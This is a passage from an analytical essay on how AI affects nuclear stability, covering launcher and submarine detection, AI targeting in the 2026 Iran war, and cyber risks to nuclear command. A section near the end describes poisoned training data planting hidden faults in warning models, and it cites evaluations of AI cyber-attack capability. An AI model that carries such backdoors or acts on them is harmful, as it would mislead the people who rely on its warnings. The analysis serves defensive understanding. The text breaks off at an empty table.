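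The defender also has some control over *t*. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the defender can time its movements around them. A research plan in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) assumes that the defender will move its launchers only when no sensor is overhead, so that the attacker's uncertainty keeps growing. Software could work out the satellite timetable as easily for the defender as for the attacker. This tactic becomes less effective as constellations grow and the gaps in coverage close, and the defender then has to rely on not being recognised.

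### Recognising a launcher in disguise

In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have told these vehicles apart from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet highways, even in the sharpest satellite pictures. A better vision model would not have helped, because the pictures would have shown no difference between them.

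Most disguises are less perfect, and a model may do well against them. But a high score on a prepared set of images can greatly overstate how reliable the model's alerts would be across a whole country. Imagine a model that recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary lorries for launchers. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it marks 95 launchers and one lorry, so 99 per cent of its alerts are right. In a country with 100 launchers and 300,000 lorries, it marks 95 launchers and 3,000 lorries, so about 3 per cent of its alerts are right. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but the country has far more lorries to mistake for launchers. For the same reason, the 95 per cent precision reported for China's Jilin-1 satellite could not be assumed to hold in a search for launchers, even if it had been measured on military trucks.

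Tracking is harder than detection because errors build up. Software that matches the right vehicle between hourly passes 95 per cent of the time will still be following the right one after a day in only 29 per cent of cases. An attacker would need good tracks on nearly every launcher at the same moment.

Decoys make the attacker's task harder. An attacker who cannot tell real launchers from decoys has to destroy them all, so 15 decoys for each launcher multiply the number of targets by 16. That cancels the benefit of cutting the time to impact from an hour to 15 minutes. Radio decoys are even cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one, and that generative AI could fill them with traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic.

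The attacker could train its models on decoys too, if it had seen them. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a sensible defender may never use all its tricks in peacetime. The attacker's software would then be exposed to some of them for the first time in the crisis. In a long conventional war, both sides could adapt, but here the attacker would have no chance to learn from failure before launching a nuclear strike that relied on the software. This seems the best reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike against trucks attractive, and it would still apply if the attacker had better computers.

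Whether missiles stay hidden still depends on how much effort each side makes. A rich state with a large road network, plenty of decoys and disciplined crews can probably keep its mobile missiles hidden, but a small state with a few dozen launchers and few usable roads might not. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable adversary could counter persistent surveillance, but they are unsure whether states will trust their countermeasures enough to refrain from building more weapons.

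### Listening for submarines

Underwater microphones can pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, propeller and hull from a long way off if the submarine is loud and the conditions are good. But modern missile submarines are very quiet, and the sea is full of other sounds from ships, waves and animals. Layers of water with different temperatures and saltiness also bend sound, so it doesn't reach some places.

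AI can help find submarines by learning what the background normally sounds like and removing it, by comparing recordings from many microphones, and by predicting where a search is most likely to succeed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research programme that aimed to build large collections of ocean data and train software by trial and error until it could track better than people. Horowitz does not report any results from the programme.

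Better signal processing might reduce the number of microphones needed to detect submarines. In a simplified model where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that can work with a signal a quarter as strong doubles each microphone's range and quadruples the area it covers. If a submarine patrols 10 million square kilometres of ocean and a microphone can detect it from 10 kilometres away, covering the area would take about 32,000 microphones, or about 8,000 with the better software. Those thousands of devices would still need power, maintenance and some way to report. The submarine's owner could also cancel out the improvement by reducing the sound the submarine makes to a quarter of its previous intensity.

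Lin stresses that machine learning works on existing data and cannot create new facts or escape the laws of physics. If a sound has faded so far into the noise that the recording holds no trace of it, a better model cannot recover it. An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that even much more advanced AI would be limited by how much information about a submarine's engine noise gets through churning seawater.

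Monitoring a narrow passage takes far fewer sensors than monitoring open ocean. Horowitz discusses the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where sensors placed in advance could report a submarine passing through. He thinks even this would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve, as well as AI. A detection in a passage also goes out of date, as it does with a launcher. After a day at a slow 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere within 222 kilometres of where it was detected, an area slightly larger than England and Wales.

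An attacker could send an underwater drone to follow a submarine. The drone would have to be quiet enough to escape notice and carry enough energy to keep up for weeks, which is hard in a small hull. It would also have to report its position. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the drone would have to surface or use sound, either of which might reveal it.

Some methods detect a submarine's waves or magnetism instead of its sound. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect in its highest-resolution mode. But that mode covers only a small area, so operators would already need to know roughly where to look. When the radar scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. Fetter and Sankaran add that a submarine travelling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves. A steel hull also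 distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so doubling a magnetic sensor's range requires making it eight times more sensitive.

The two former officials in the ChinaTalk interview disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire, once the State Department's leading expert on Russian and American nuclear arms, thinks it will be infeasible to keep hiding a vessel hundreds of feet long. He says that AI separates signal from noise, so hunters will need much less signal, and he would not count on concealment for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, does not think the oceans will become transparent soon. He expects submarines to use AI too, to avoid detection.

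McGuire argues from a trend and does not name a signal from a slow, deep submarine that would reach the sensors. Vaddi has the better case on the physics for now, but McGuire is more persuasive about planning. The United States expects its new Columbia-class submarines to serve for decades, and nobody knows how good sensors will be in 2060. McGuire wants the country to keep the submarines but plan for the possibility that they are less safe than it now believes. One hedge would be to put some missiles on trucks as well, so that some would stay hidden even if a breakthrough exposed the submarines. Vaddi thinks even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

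### When the belief is wrong

Tracking can be dangerous even when it is inaccurate. Suppose state A has software that maps state B's launchers, but a quarter of the markers are on decoys or ordinary lorries. If A's leaders trust the map, they may wrongly believe that a first strike could succeed. If B's leaders suspect that A has such a map, they may want to scatter their launchers early, fire on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch without further orders. Each of these steps would make B's forces harder to destroy, but would also make an accident or a misreading more likely.

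Partial surveillance could have a similar effect. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker who cannot follow launchers on the road may still see them getting ready to leave their garrison. In a crisis, the attacker could see this as its last chance to strike them there, so B's attempt to make itself safer by moving them might bring on the attack it feared.

B has no good way to find out how well A's software works. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, which British and American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Improving a tracking model releases nothing that another country could collect. For the same reason, Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts that much of this arms race will stay hidden in algorithms and data centres.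 A could not easily reassure B, either. Lin points out that satellites can see silos and submarines under construction but not computer code, and that an inspector could not be sure what a given computer was doing.

A's doubts about such a system may keep it from attacking. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would accept it. There is good reason to think the president would not, since nobody could fully test the claim without attacking, and a small error could lead to the destruction of several cities. But B cannot see how doubtful A's leaders are, so it may prepare for an attack even if they would never act on the system's claim.

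American policy gives other states some reason to worry. Vaddi says in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States wants its adversaries to have secure retaliatory forces in peacetime, because that keeps everyone calm, but would want to find and destroy those forces in a nuclear war. He doubts that Washington would give up that ability.

Better surveillance can also ease mistrust, as the Tsinghua report argued, but satellites that count launchers record their locations too. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists the survivability of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk, but warns that leaders will struggle to judge how AI has changed the military balance.

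### Why insecure states may gamble on AI

Horowitz connects this fear to how a state uses AI in its own nuclear forces. He argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from a warning system that reacts a few minutes faster, or from an uncrewed submarine that can stay at sea for years, and has a lot to lose if either malfunctions. A state that fears losing everything in the first half-hour may accept some loss of reliability in exchange for speed and endurance.

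In Horowitz's account, the danger also depends on timing. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Horowitz thinks the first period is the most dangerous, because leaders may rely on automated warning that does not work well, or overrate their surveillance and take chances in a crisis. The worst case would therefore be an insecure state that adopts AI early, while people still trust it too much.

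Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also points to Russia, whose president spoke in 2018 of Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how states will behave, and expects the coming years to provide an answer.

The Russian example is weaker than it looks. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and Horowitz himself attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its weakness in conventional forces. He also argues that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and McGuire explains Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order, in much the same way. Insecurity, conventional weakness and distrust could all lead to the same choice, so researchers cannot tell from one country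 which of them matters. North Korea presents the same problem because it is both insecure and autocratic. Researchers might learn more from Pakistan or India.

The American record does not quite fit the theory, either. The United States has some of the most secure retaliatory forces in the world, yet its officers have said that AI must be part of their next command network. Horowitz could answer that his claim concerns dangerous uses, such as automated responses to warning, and not routing messages or comparing plans. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone must first decide which uses are dangerous.

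Even so, the argument shows how hunting for submarines and launchers could be dangerous whether or not it finds any. If A's programme convinces B that its own forces are no longer safe, B may respond by automating more of its warning and shortening the time its leaders have to think. A would then face a greater risk of a mistaken launch. Horowitz adds in a footnote that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles could reduce an insecure state's need for such risky uses of AI. On that view, a rival's decision to build more mobile launchers, which usually causes alarm, might be safer for everyone than what it would otherwise be most likely to do to protect itself.

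## How does AI enter strike planning and targeting?

After locating a launcher, an attacker still has to choose a weapon for it, work out how and when that weapon will arrive, and present the strike to a leader as an option. AI could speed up all of this work. Governments keep most details of nuclear planning secret, so the best evidence comes from conventional targeting, especially the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Nuclear and conventional targeting use fairly similar methods, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) doctrine for nuclear operations refers planners to the same targeting cycle that American forces use for conventional weapons.

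### How planners build a nuclear strike

An American nuclear plan begins with the President's guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn that guidance into more detailed instructions, and STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate targets. Engineers working for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) model how each structure would respond to explosions of different sizes, and the agency records the result as a vulnerability number.

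Planners next match weapons to targets, a step called weaponeering. They choose the yield (explosive power), the aim point and the height of the explosion. Force planners then assign particular missiles and aircraft and work out routes and timing. Timing matters partly because one warhead's explosion can weaken the effect of another, which the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020) calls fratricide. Finally, according to the Department of Defense, advisers brief the President on the chance of success and on the diplomatic, legal and military implications.

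AI could enter at every step. The table lists possibilities, not known American practice.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What it could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Checking old plans against new instructions | A summary may narrow what the President meant |
| Target development | Sorting images, finding sites, modelling buildings | An outdated record may rise to the top of a list |
| Weaponeering | Comparing thousands of combinations of yield, height and aim point | Planners may see only the options that score well on one measure |
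| Routes and timing | Scheduling aircraft, missiles and refuelling | A faster route may cross a country that takes it for an attack |
| Consequences | Estimating blast and fallout in the day's weather | Exact-looking casualty figures may hide guesses about the enemy's response |
| Options for the leader | Drafting and comparing choices | Order and wording may favour one choice |

Planners summarise a strike's prospects in a number called damage expectancy. To calculate it, they multiply the probabilities that a weapon works, that it survives any enemy attack before launch, that it gets through the enemy's defences, and that its explosion does the required damage. With invented values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the damage expectancy is about 0.69. A second, independent weapon raises it to just over 0.9, so planners often assign two weapons to an important target.

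The formula does not account for the chance that planners have misidentified the target. If one in five targets of a certain kind is misidentified, the chance of destroying the right target falls from 0.9 to about 0.72. Extra weapons do not help, because they all go to the same wrong place. AI could keep the formula's inputs more up to date and still misidentify the target.

### Months of planning, or minutes

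Planners prepare most nuclear options long before a crisis, which gives them time to estimate effects, look for unintended consequences and consult lawyers. Adaptive planning covers targets that emerge or move during a conflict. Planners may fit a new target into an existing plan, modify a plan made for a similar crisis, or write a new one. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to matter in adaptive planning because it could keep generating, comparing and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrives. Officers would review the changes and could override them.

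AI would save the most time in adaptive planning, where people also have the least time to find mistakes. If software cuts the time to draft an option from two hours to two minutes, as General Cotton hoped, staff could spend the saved time checking the option. A commander could instead use that time to strike sooner or plan more strikes. In Iran, the saved time seems to have gone largely into striking more targets.

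### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate the search of drone video for signs of insurgents, according to *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026). Its first head was Jack Shanahan, who now warns about AI in the systems around nuclear decisions. Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The data company Palantir took over. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages.

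Maven's models were in use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, but it could not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

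The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. But *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences for the system. As a combatant command, STRATCOM presumably has them too, but that does not show that it uses Maven for nuclear planning.

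The comparison with 2003 measures staffing but not errors, and its baseline is uncertain. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that in 2003 some 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets, whereas for Iran one person planned twice as many in two weeks. That would be a gain of more than a thousandfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Army's case. The two claims may cover different parts of the job, and Sankar was promoting his own product. The work clearly takes far fewer people than it did, but neither ratio is reliable.

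### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Trump administration put the total at 11,000 on the war's 32nd day, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 at the one-month mark. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds.

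Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. This is the only published accuracy figure, and it does not measure how often strikes hit the wrong thing. People choose among Maven's detections, and many of the targets in Iran were buildings on old lists, which nobody needed software to detect. The Pentagon has not published the share of strikes that were mistaken.

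It also has not said how long people spent reviewing each target. If 2,000 people worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, each target would get a total of 48 hours of staff time, compared with about 29 minutes if only 20 people did the work. The actual figure for Iran could be higher, because planners had prepared many targets in advance, or lower, because the staff had other work. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the review time was "exceedingly small".

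The speed of the strikes did not decide the war either. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets on his list, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks that leaders mistook the pace and scale of strikes for victory.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, but by about 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and the school had its own website.

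An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the planners, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told the Los Angeles Times about several other failures: the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, cuts had left fewer staff to work on protecting civilians, and people had relied too much on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some of Cooper's staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence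 its software was at fault.

Former officers gave a different account to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Nothing published so far shows that AI chose the school as a target. The two accounts are largely compatible. People created the false record, and others then checked it less carefully because they thought a machine was checking it. This is automation bias, which can occur even when software works as promised.

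Minab also suggests that slow planning is not necessarily safe. The compound was probably a deliberate target, on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so reviewers had years to find the mistake. The last review was short, but the earlier ones had also missed it.

Nuclear planners may also rely on MIDB's ageing records. The Department of Defense says that planners keep the vulnerability numbers for nuclear targets in the DIA's target database, which it describes as the national repository for general military intelligence. That description fits MIDB, which the DIA oversees, although the department does not name it. Nuclear planners presumably check their own targets more carefully, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

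### When a conventional target also serves nuclear forces

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign could not show what happens when a fast conventional war damages an enemy's nuclear forces. Such damage is likely because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled. The United States and some NATO allies, for example, have fighters that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, so an enemy would have good reason to hit their airfields even in a purely conventional war.

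AI enters strike planning when software nominates a target because of its conventional role. For example, a record may correctly list a radar as part of the air defences but omit that it also warns of missile attack. The software ranks the radar highly because destroying it would open a route for bombers. A reviewer with half an hour confirms that it is a military radar, and the strike goes ahead. The enemy's leaders see an attack on part of their nuclear warning system.

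The number of strikes matters as much as the quality of each review. If one in 100 targets also serves nuclear forces and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, there is a 65 per cent chance that they miss at least one on a day with 1,000 targets. A staff that could handle only 50 targets a day would take 20 days to reach the same risk, and either government might notice the problem and send a warning in that time.

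Under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Joint Chiefs quote, the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The review's examples include attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. Another government could plausibly reason in the same way.

Software could also reduce this danger by comparing every proposed target with a list of sites that might serve nuclear forces and sending any match to a senior officer. After the Minab strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. Similar tools could check whether a target also has a nuclear role. These checks would catch only sites that intelligence agencies already suspect, and states have reasons to hide how their nuclear command works. The checks would also have to be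 compulsory. Even ordinary target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it before the Minab strike.

### Stopping missiles before they fly

In a "left of launch" operation, a state attacks missiles before they take off. The first public use of the term appears to be a 2014 memorandum between the heads of the US Army and Navy, according to The New Republic. They wanted cheaper missile defences that were easier to sustain, and the memorandum mentions left-of-launch and other non-kinetic means, which interfere with missiles without blowing them up. Cyberattack is the usual example. In 2019 a Pentagon review of missile defence added attacks on the missiles themselves. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability and that Russia and China would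 not accept the American description of it as defence.

There is a serious case for destroying a nuclear missile before launch. If North Korea were really about to fire one at a city, destroying it on the ground might save hundreds of thousands of people, because an interceptor might miss it after launch. AI could help by recognising launch preparations, finding the launcher and planning the strike before it moved.

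But the strike must come before the launch, so it has to be based on a prediction. In the invented crisis over the misread fuel trucks, a planner working left of launch would see six targets about to disappear and have a strong reason to hurry.

The victim would also find it hard to tell a limited operation from the start of a disarming attack. Suppose country B has 100 launchers that look alike, 60 with conventional missiles and 40 with nuclear ones. Country A wants to destroy only the conventional missiles but cannot tell them apart. If A destroys 50 launchers, B will on average lose 20 of its 40 nuclear missiles without a nuclear explosion. A may regard this as missile defence, but B's leaders would have to decide whether to use the remaining 20 before losing those too. An assurance that A was aiming only at the conventional missiles would do little to reassure them.

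This danger grows as planning gets faster, because B would see a rapid series of strikes with no pause to ask what A intended. Public evidence does not show that the United States has an AI-driven plan of this kind against a nuclear-armed state.

### Better options and the temptation to use them

Supporters of AI in planning argue that it would give a leader more choices, including less destructive ones. American nuclear strategy has called for limited options for over six decades, according to the Joint Chiefs, because an enemy might not believe a threat to answer a small attack with an enormous one. According to the Nautilus Institute, internal STRATCOM documents also present modelling and legal review as ways to help keep nuclear plans within the rules of war.

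AI could plausibly help with the physical calculations planners use to reduce civilian harm. Planners can lower the yield, improve accuracy, use several small weapons instead of a large one, explode the weapon high enough to avoid much fallout, or move the aim point away from a town. Software could test far more combinations of these than a human staff could. Better accuracy can greatly reduce the yield needed. The distance at which blast destroys a hard target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the expected miss would let a weapon with about an eighth of the yield do the same job. AI could also improve conventional options enough that a leader would not need a nuclear one.

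Evidence from conventional strikes gives little reason to assume that AI will reduce civilian harm. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced it, and reports that harm increased. It is unclear whether Maven was the cause, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified and a change in the campaign's pace or rules could have had the same effect. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to prevent it and therefore do not get them. He also wants militaries to check the results of strikes, since nobody can otherwise know whether the tools are helping, but there are almost no results to check for nuclear strikes.

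If software makes a strike less deadly, leaders may be more willing to order it. Suppose a limited strike would kill 50,000 people directly and has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a war that kills 10 million. The expected toll is 50,000 plus 2 million. If software cuts the direct deaths to 5,000, the total falls by only about 2 per cent, and a leader who became 3 per cent more likely to order the strike would cancel the benefit. If the software also cut the chance of a wider war to 10 per cent, the expected toll would roughly halve, and the leader would have to become about twice as likely to strike to cancel the benefit.

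So the argument depends mostly on how the enemy would respond, and AI has little data for predicting that. The U.S. Air Force says that controlling escalation is perhaps the most difficult task for planners, and warns that an action one side sees as restraint may look like escalation to the other. Official claims for limited nuclear use have also become more modest. The War Zone's *Pentagon Warns Of An "Increased Potential" For Nuclear Conflict* compares two editions of the Joint Chiefs' doctrine. The 2019 edition said that using nuclear weapons could create conditions for "decisive results", while the 2020 edition says only that limited options can help restore deterrence, and that this is not certain.

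Klare worries that AI might generate options that are too escalatory. An option that looks restrained could be just as dangerous if its apparent precision persuades a leader that the whole exchange can be controlled. Planners could counter this by showing the estimate of direct deaths next to an equally prominent range for deaths in a wider war, even if that range runs from zero to many millions. They could also require every set of options to include a non-nuclear response and a decision to wait. If asked, AI could draft both as quickly as it drafts a strike.

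## How does AI change cyber operations against nuclear forces?

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), the physicist James Acton calls it fanciful to imagine a hidden switch that would prevent missile launches by permanently shutting down an enemy's nuclear command network. Given enough time, a state could find ways to fire its weapons without electronics, and some states may have prepared them already. Acton thinks the most an attacker could hope for is a "pause button", and even that would probably work badly because nuclear-armed states are likely to have several command systems that would not all fail together.

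He worries more that the people who run a network could mistake an intruder who only wants to read data for one who is about to disable it. AI could make such intrusions more common, and AI systems inside a nuclear enterprise give intruders something new to tamper with.

### What an intruder could gain

Cyber espionage copies data from a network without damaging it. The positions of mobile missiles would be especially valuable to an intruder. Satellites can observe a launcher only when they pass overhead, but an intruder who could read its position in the owner's records could follow it continuously. The owner can prevent this by keeping no such records. For example, only the people on board an American missile submarine know where it is during a patrol. An owner who suspects an intruder can also plant false positions in the records.

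Spying can be purely defensive. Each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to fire, especially during a crisis.

A cyberattack might disrupt a network, for example by blinding a warning system just before a missile strike or by delaying orders to the crews. Even a short delay could help the attacker destroy more weapons on the ground, and the attacker's missile defences would then face a smaller and less coordinated retaliation.

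An attacker could also leave the network running and corrupt its data. Stuxnet, a virus reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing operators falsely reassuring readings. Bombing a radar alerts its owner to an attack, but false data may look like a quiet day or an equipment fault. In November 1979, American officers dismissed a false warning of an attack because data directly from the sensors contradicted the display, a check that would fail if an attacker corrupted both.

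### Why a defender may mistake spying for attack

Suppose states A and B are in a crisis, and B's engineers find an unknown program in the network that carries B's missile warnings. A's intelligence service put it there to learn whether B was about to fire, and the program cannot do any damage. B's engineers may need longer to establish that than B's leaders are willing to wait. Even if the engineers find that the program can only copy data, A could use the same weakness in the network to insert something worse until B finds and fixes that weakness. B's leaders might also be alarmed even if they believe A is only spying, because A could use the information to target B's launchers.

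Acton compares cyber intrusion with physical surveillance. In a crisis, a state usually cannot tell whether its camouflage is working, but if it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that at least some of its cyber defences have failed.

B's leaders may learn very little about A's purpose from the discovery. If spying and sabotage require the same access to the network, finding that access is not evidence for one over the other. B's leaders then have to rely on what they already believed about A, and in a crisis they are likely to believe the worst.

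The likely reaction depends on which state has been hacked. Acton thinks China or Russia might see American spying as an attempt to prevent them from retaliating, which would pressure them to use their weapons early. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive. But it might interpret an intrusion into its warning system as a Russian attempt to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike, because those defences use the same data.

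A sophisticated cyberattack might leave no trace, so a state that thinks its adversary is very skilled could reasonably suspect one without evidence, and might then blame the adversary for an ordinary malfunction. If a faulty chip produced thousands of false missiles on a display today, as one did in June 1980, officers would have to ask whether somebody had tampered with it. Acton adds that operators may prefer to explain a malfunction as tampering if they would otherwise get the blame. Suspicion of a cyberattack could also last much longer than a false missile warning, which ends when no missiles arrive.

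The defender may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Malicious software can also spread by accident from a conventional military network into a nuclear one. Entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems makes this more likely. Acton (2018) warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

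Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear forces are to cyberattack. Acton quotes three Russian specialists who argued that command systems for strategic weapons are probably not vulnerable because they are isolated and well protected. Another influential Russian scholar thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system. Two Chinese scholars reported that analysts in China were acutely aware of possible weaknesses in their country's system.

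Acton explains how an intrusion could lead to escalation, but he does not show that an intrusion has ever brought two states close to nuclear war or estimate how likely that is. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution as saying that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any kind of AI-powered military crisis.

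Even if no hacker ever got in, fear of intrusion could lead a state to take measures that make a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely. A state that distrusts its communications might authorise junior officers to launch without further orders. It might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, in case hackers used them to block a launch the leader had ordered.

### More intrusions and less time to judge them

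AI could increase the number of intrusions by making expert skills easier to obtain. As an invented example, suppose intruders get into a state's nuclear-related networks ten times a year, and the state discovers one in five intrusions, at random times. The chance of at least one discovery during a two-week crisis is about 7 per cent. With 100 intrusions a year, it is about 54 per cent. Many of these intrusions would have nothing to do with the crisis, but the state would have no quick way to tell.

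Limits on access to the best models will slow this spread only for a while. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found that recent models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading restricted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AI could also speed up each intrusion. In August 2026, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said that AI agents now complete in minutes and seconds reconnaissance and preparation that once took months or years. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports the claim without measurements, and Hensley made it while arguing for faster defences. Even a smaller speed-up would be a problem for defenders because it would leave them less time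 to identify the attacker, and attribution usually becomes more accurate with time.

In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

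AI agents could also make an intruder's purpose harder to determine, although this is an inference from how they work and not a documented case. Engineers can take apart an ordinary malicious program and see what it can do. But an agent can write new code during an intrusion, so the code engineers find may reveal little about what the agent would have done next. Its instructions may be on a computer in another country, where its operator could change the task from spying to sabotage without leaving any sign in the victim's network.

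### Tampering with the AI itself

A state that uses AI for warning or planning has to protect the model as well as the network. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, warns that corrupted training data or altered code could plant hidden faults in a model. Once the model is in use, manipulated inputs could distort its analysis of warning data or make it reveal secrets. The memo adds that these problems could spread unnoticed because large models are hard to inspect.

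Corrupted training data causes a model to make particular mistakes. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, say that people often notice the corruption only after the model has made such a mistake. Somebody can also manipulate the input to a model that is otherwise sound. A change to an image that no person could detect may be enough to make the model misclassify it.

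For missile warning, the most serious result would be a model that worked normally for years and then failed to recognise a real attack. Routine tests might never reveal the fault, because it would appear only in conditions the tests did not include. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggested that corrupting training data may be easier than researchers had believed. Classified sensor records used to train a warning model would probably be harder to tamper with than the public text used to train an LLM. But a warning model also needs simulated attacks, so the suppliers of those simulations would need protection too.

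Suspected tampering could cause trouble by itself. If B's engineers find corrupted training data during a crisis, they must either switch off a tool that officers now depend on or keep using one that may be wrong. Officers who distrust the model might dismiss a correct warning. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how interference with military AI could threaten strategic stability, since most assume that the systems work.

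### What AI systems could do by September 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of the Anthropic model in April 2026. Some were self-contained puzzles that required the model to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Others took place on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack requires many steps in sequence. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One of the ranges, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

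OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-6 Astra, and published the results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Tester | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
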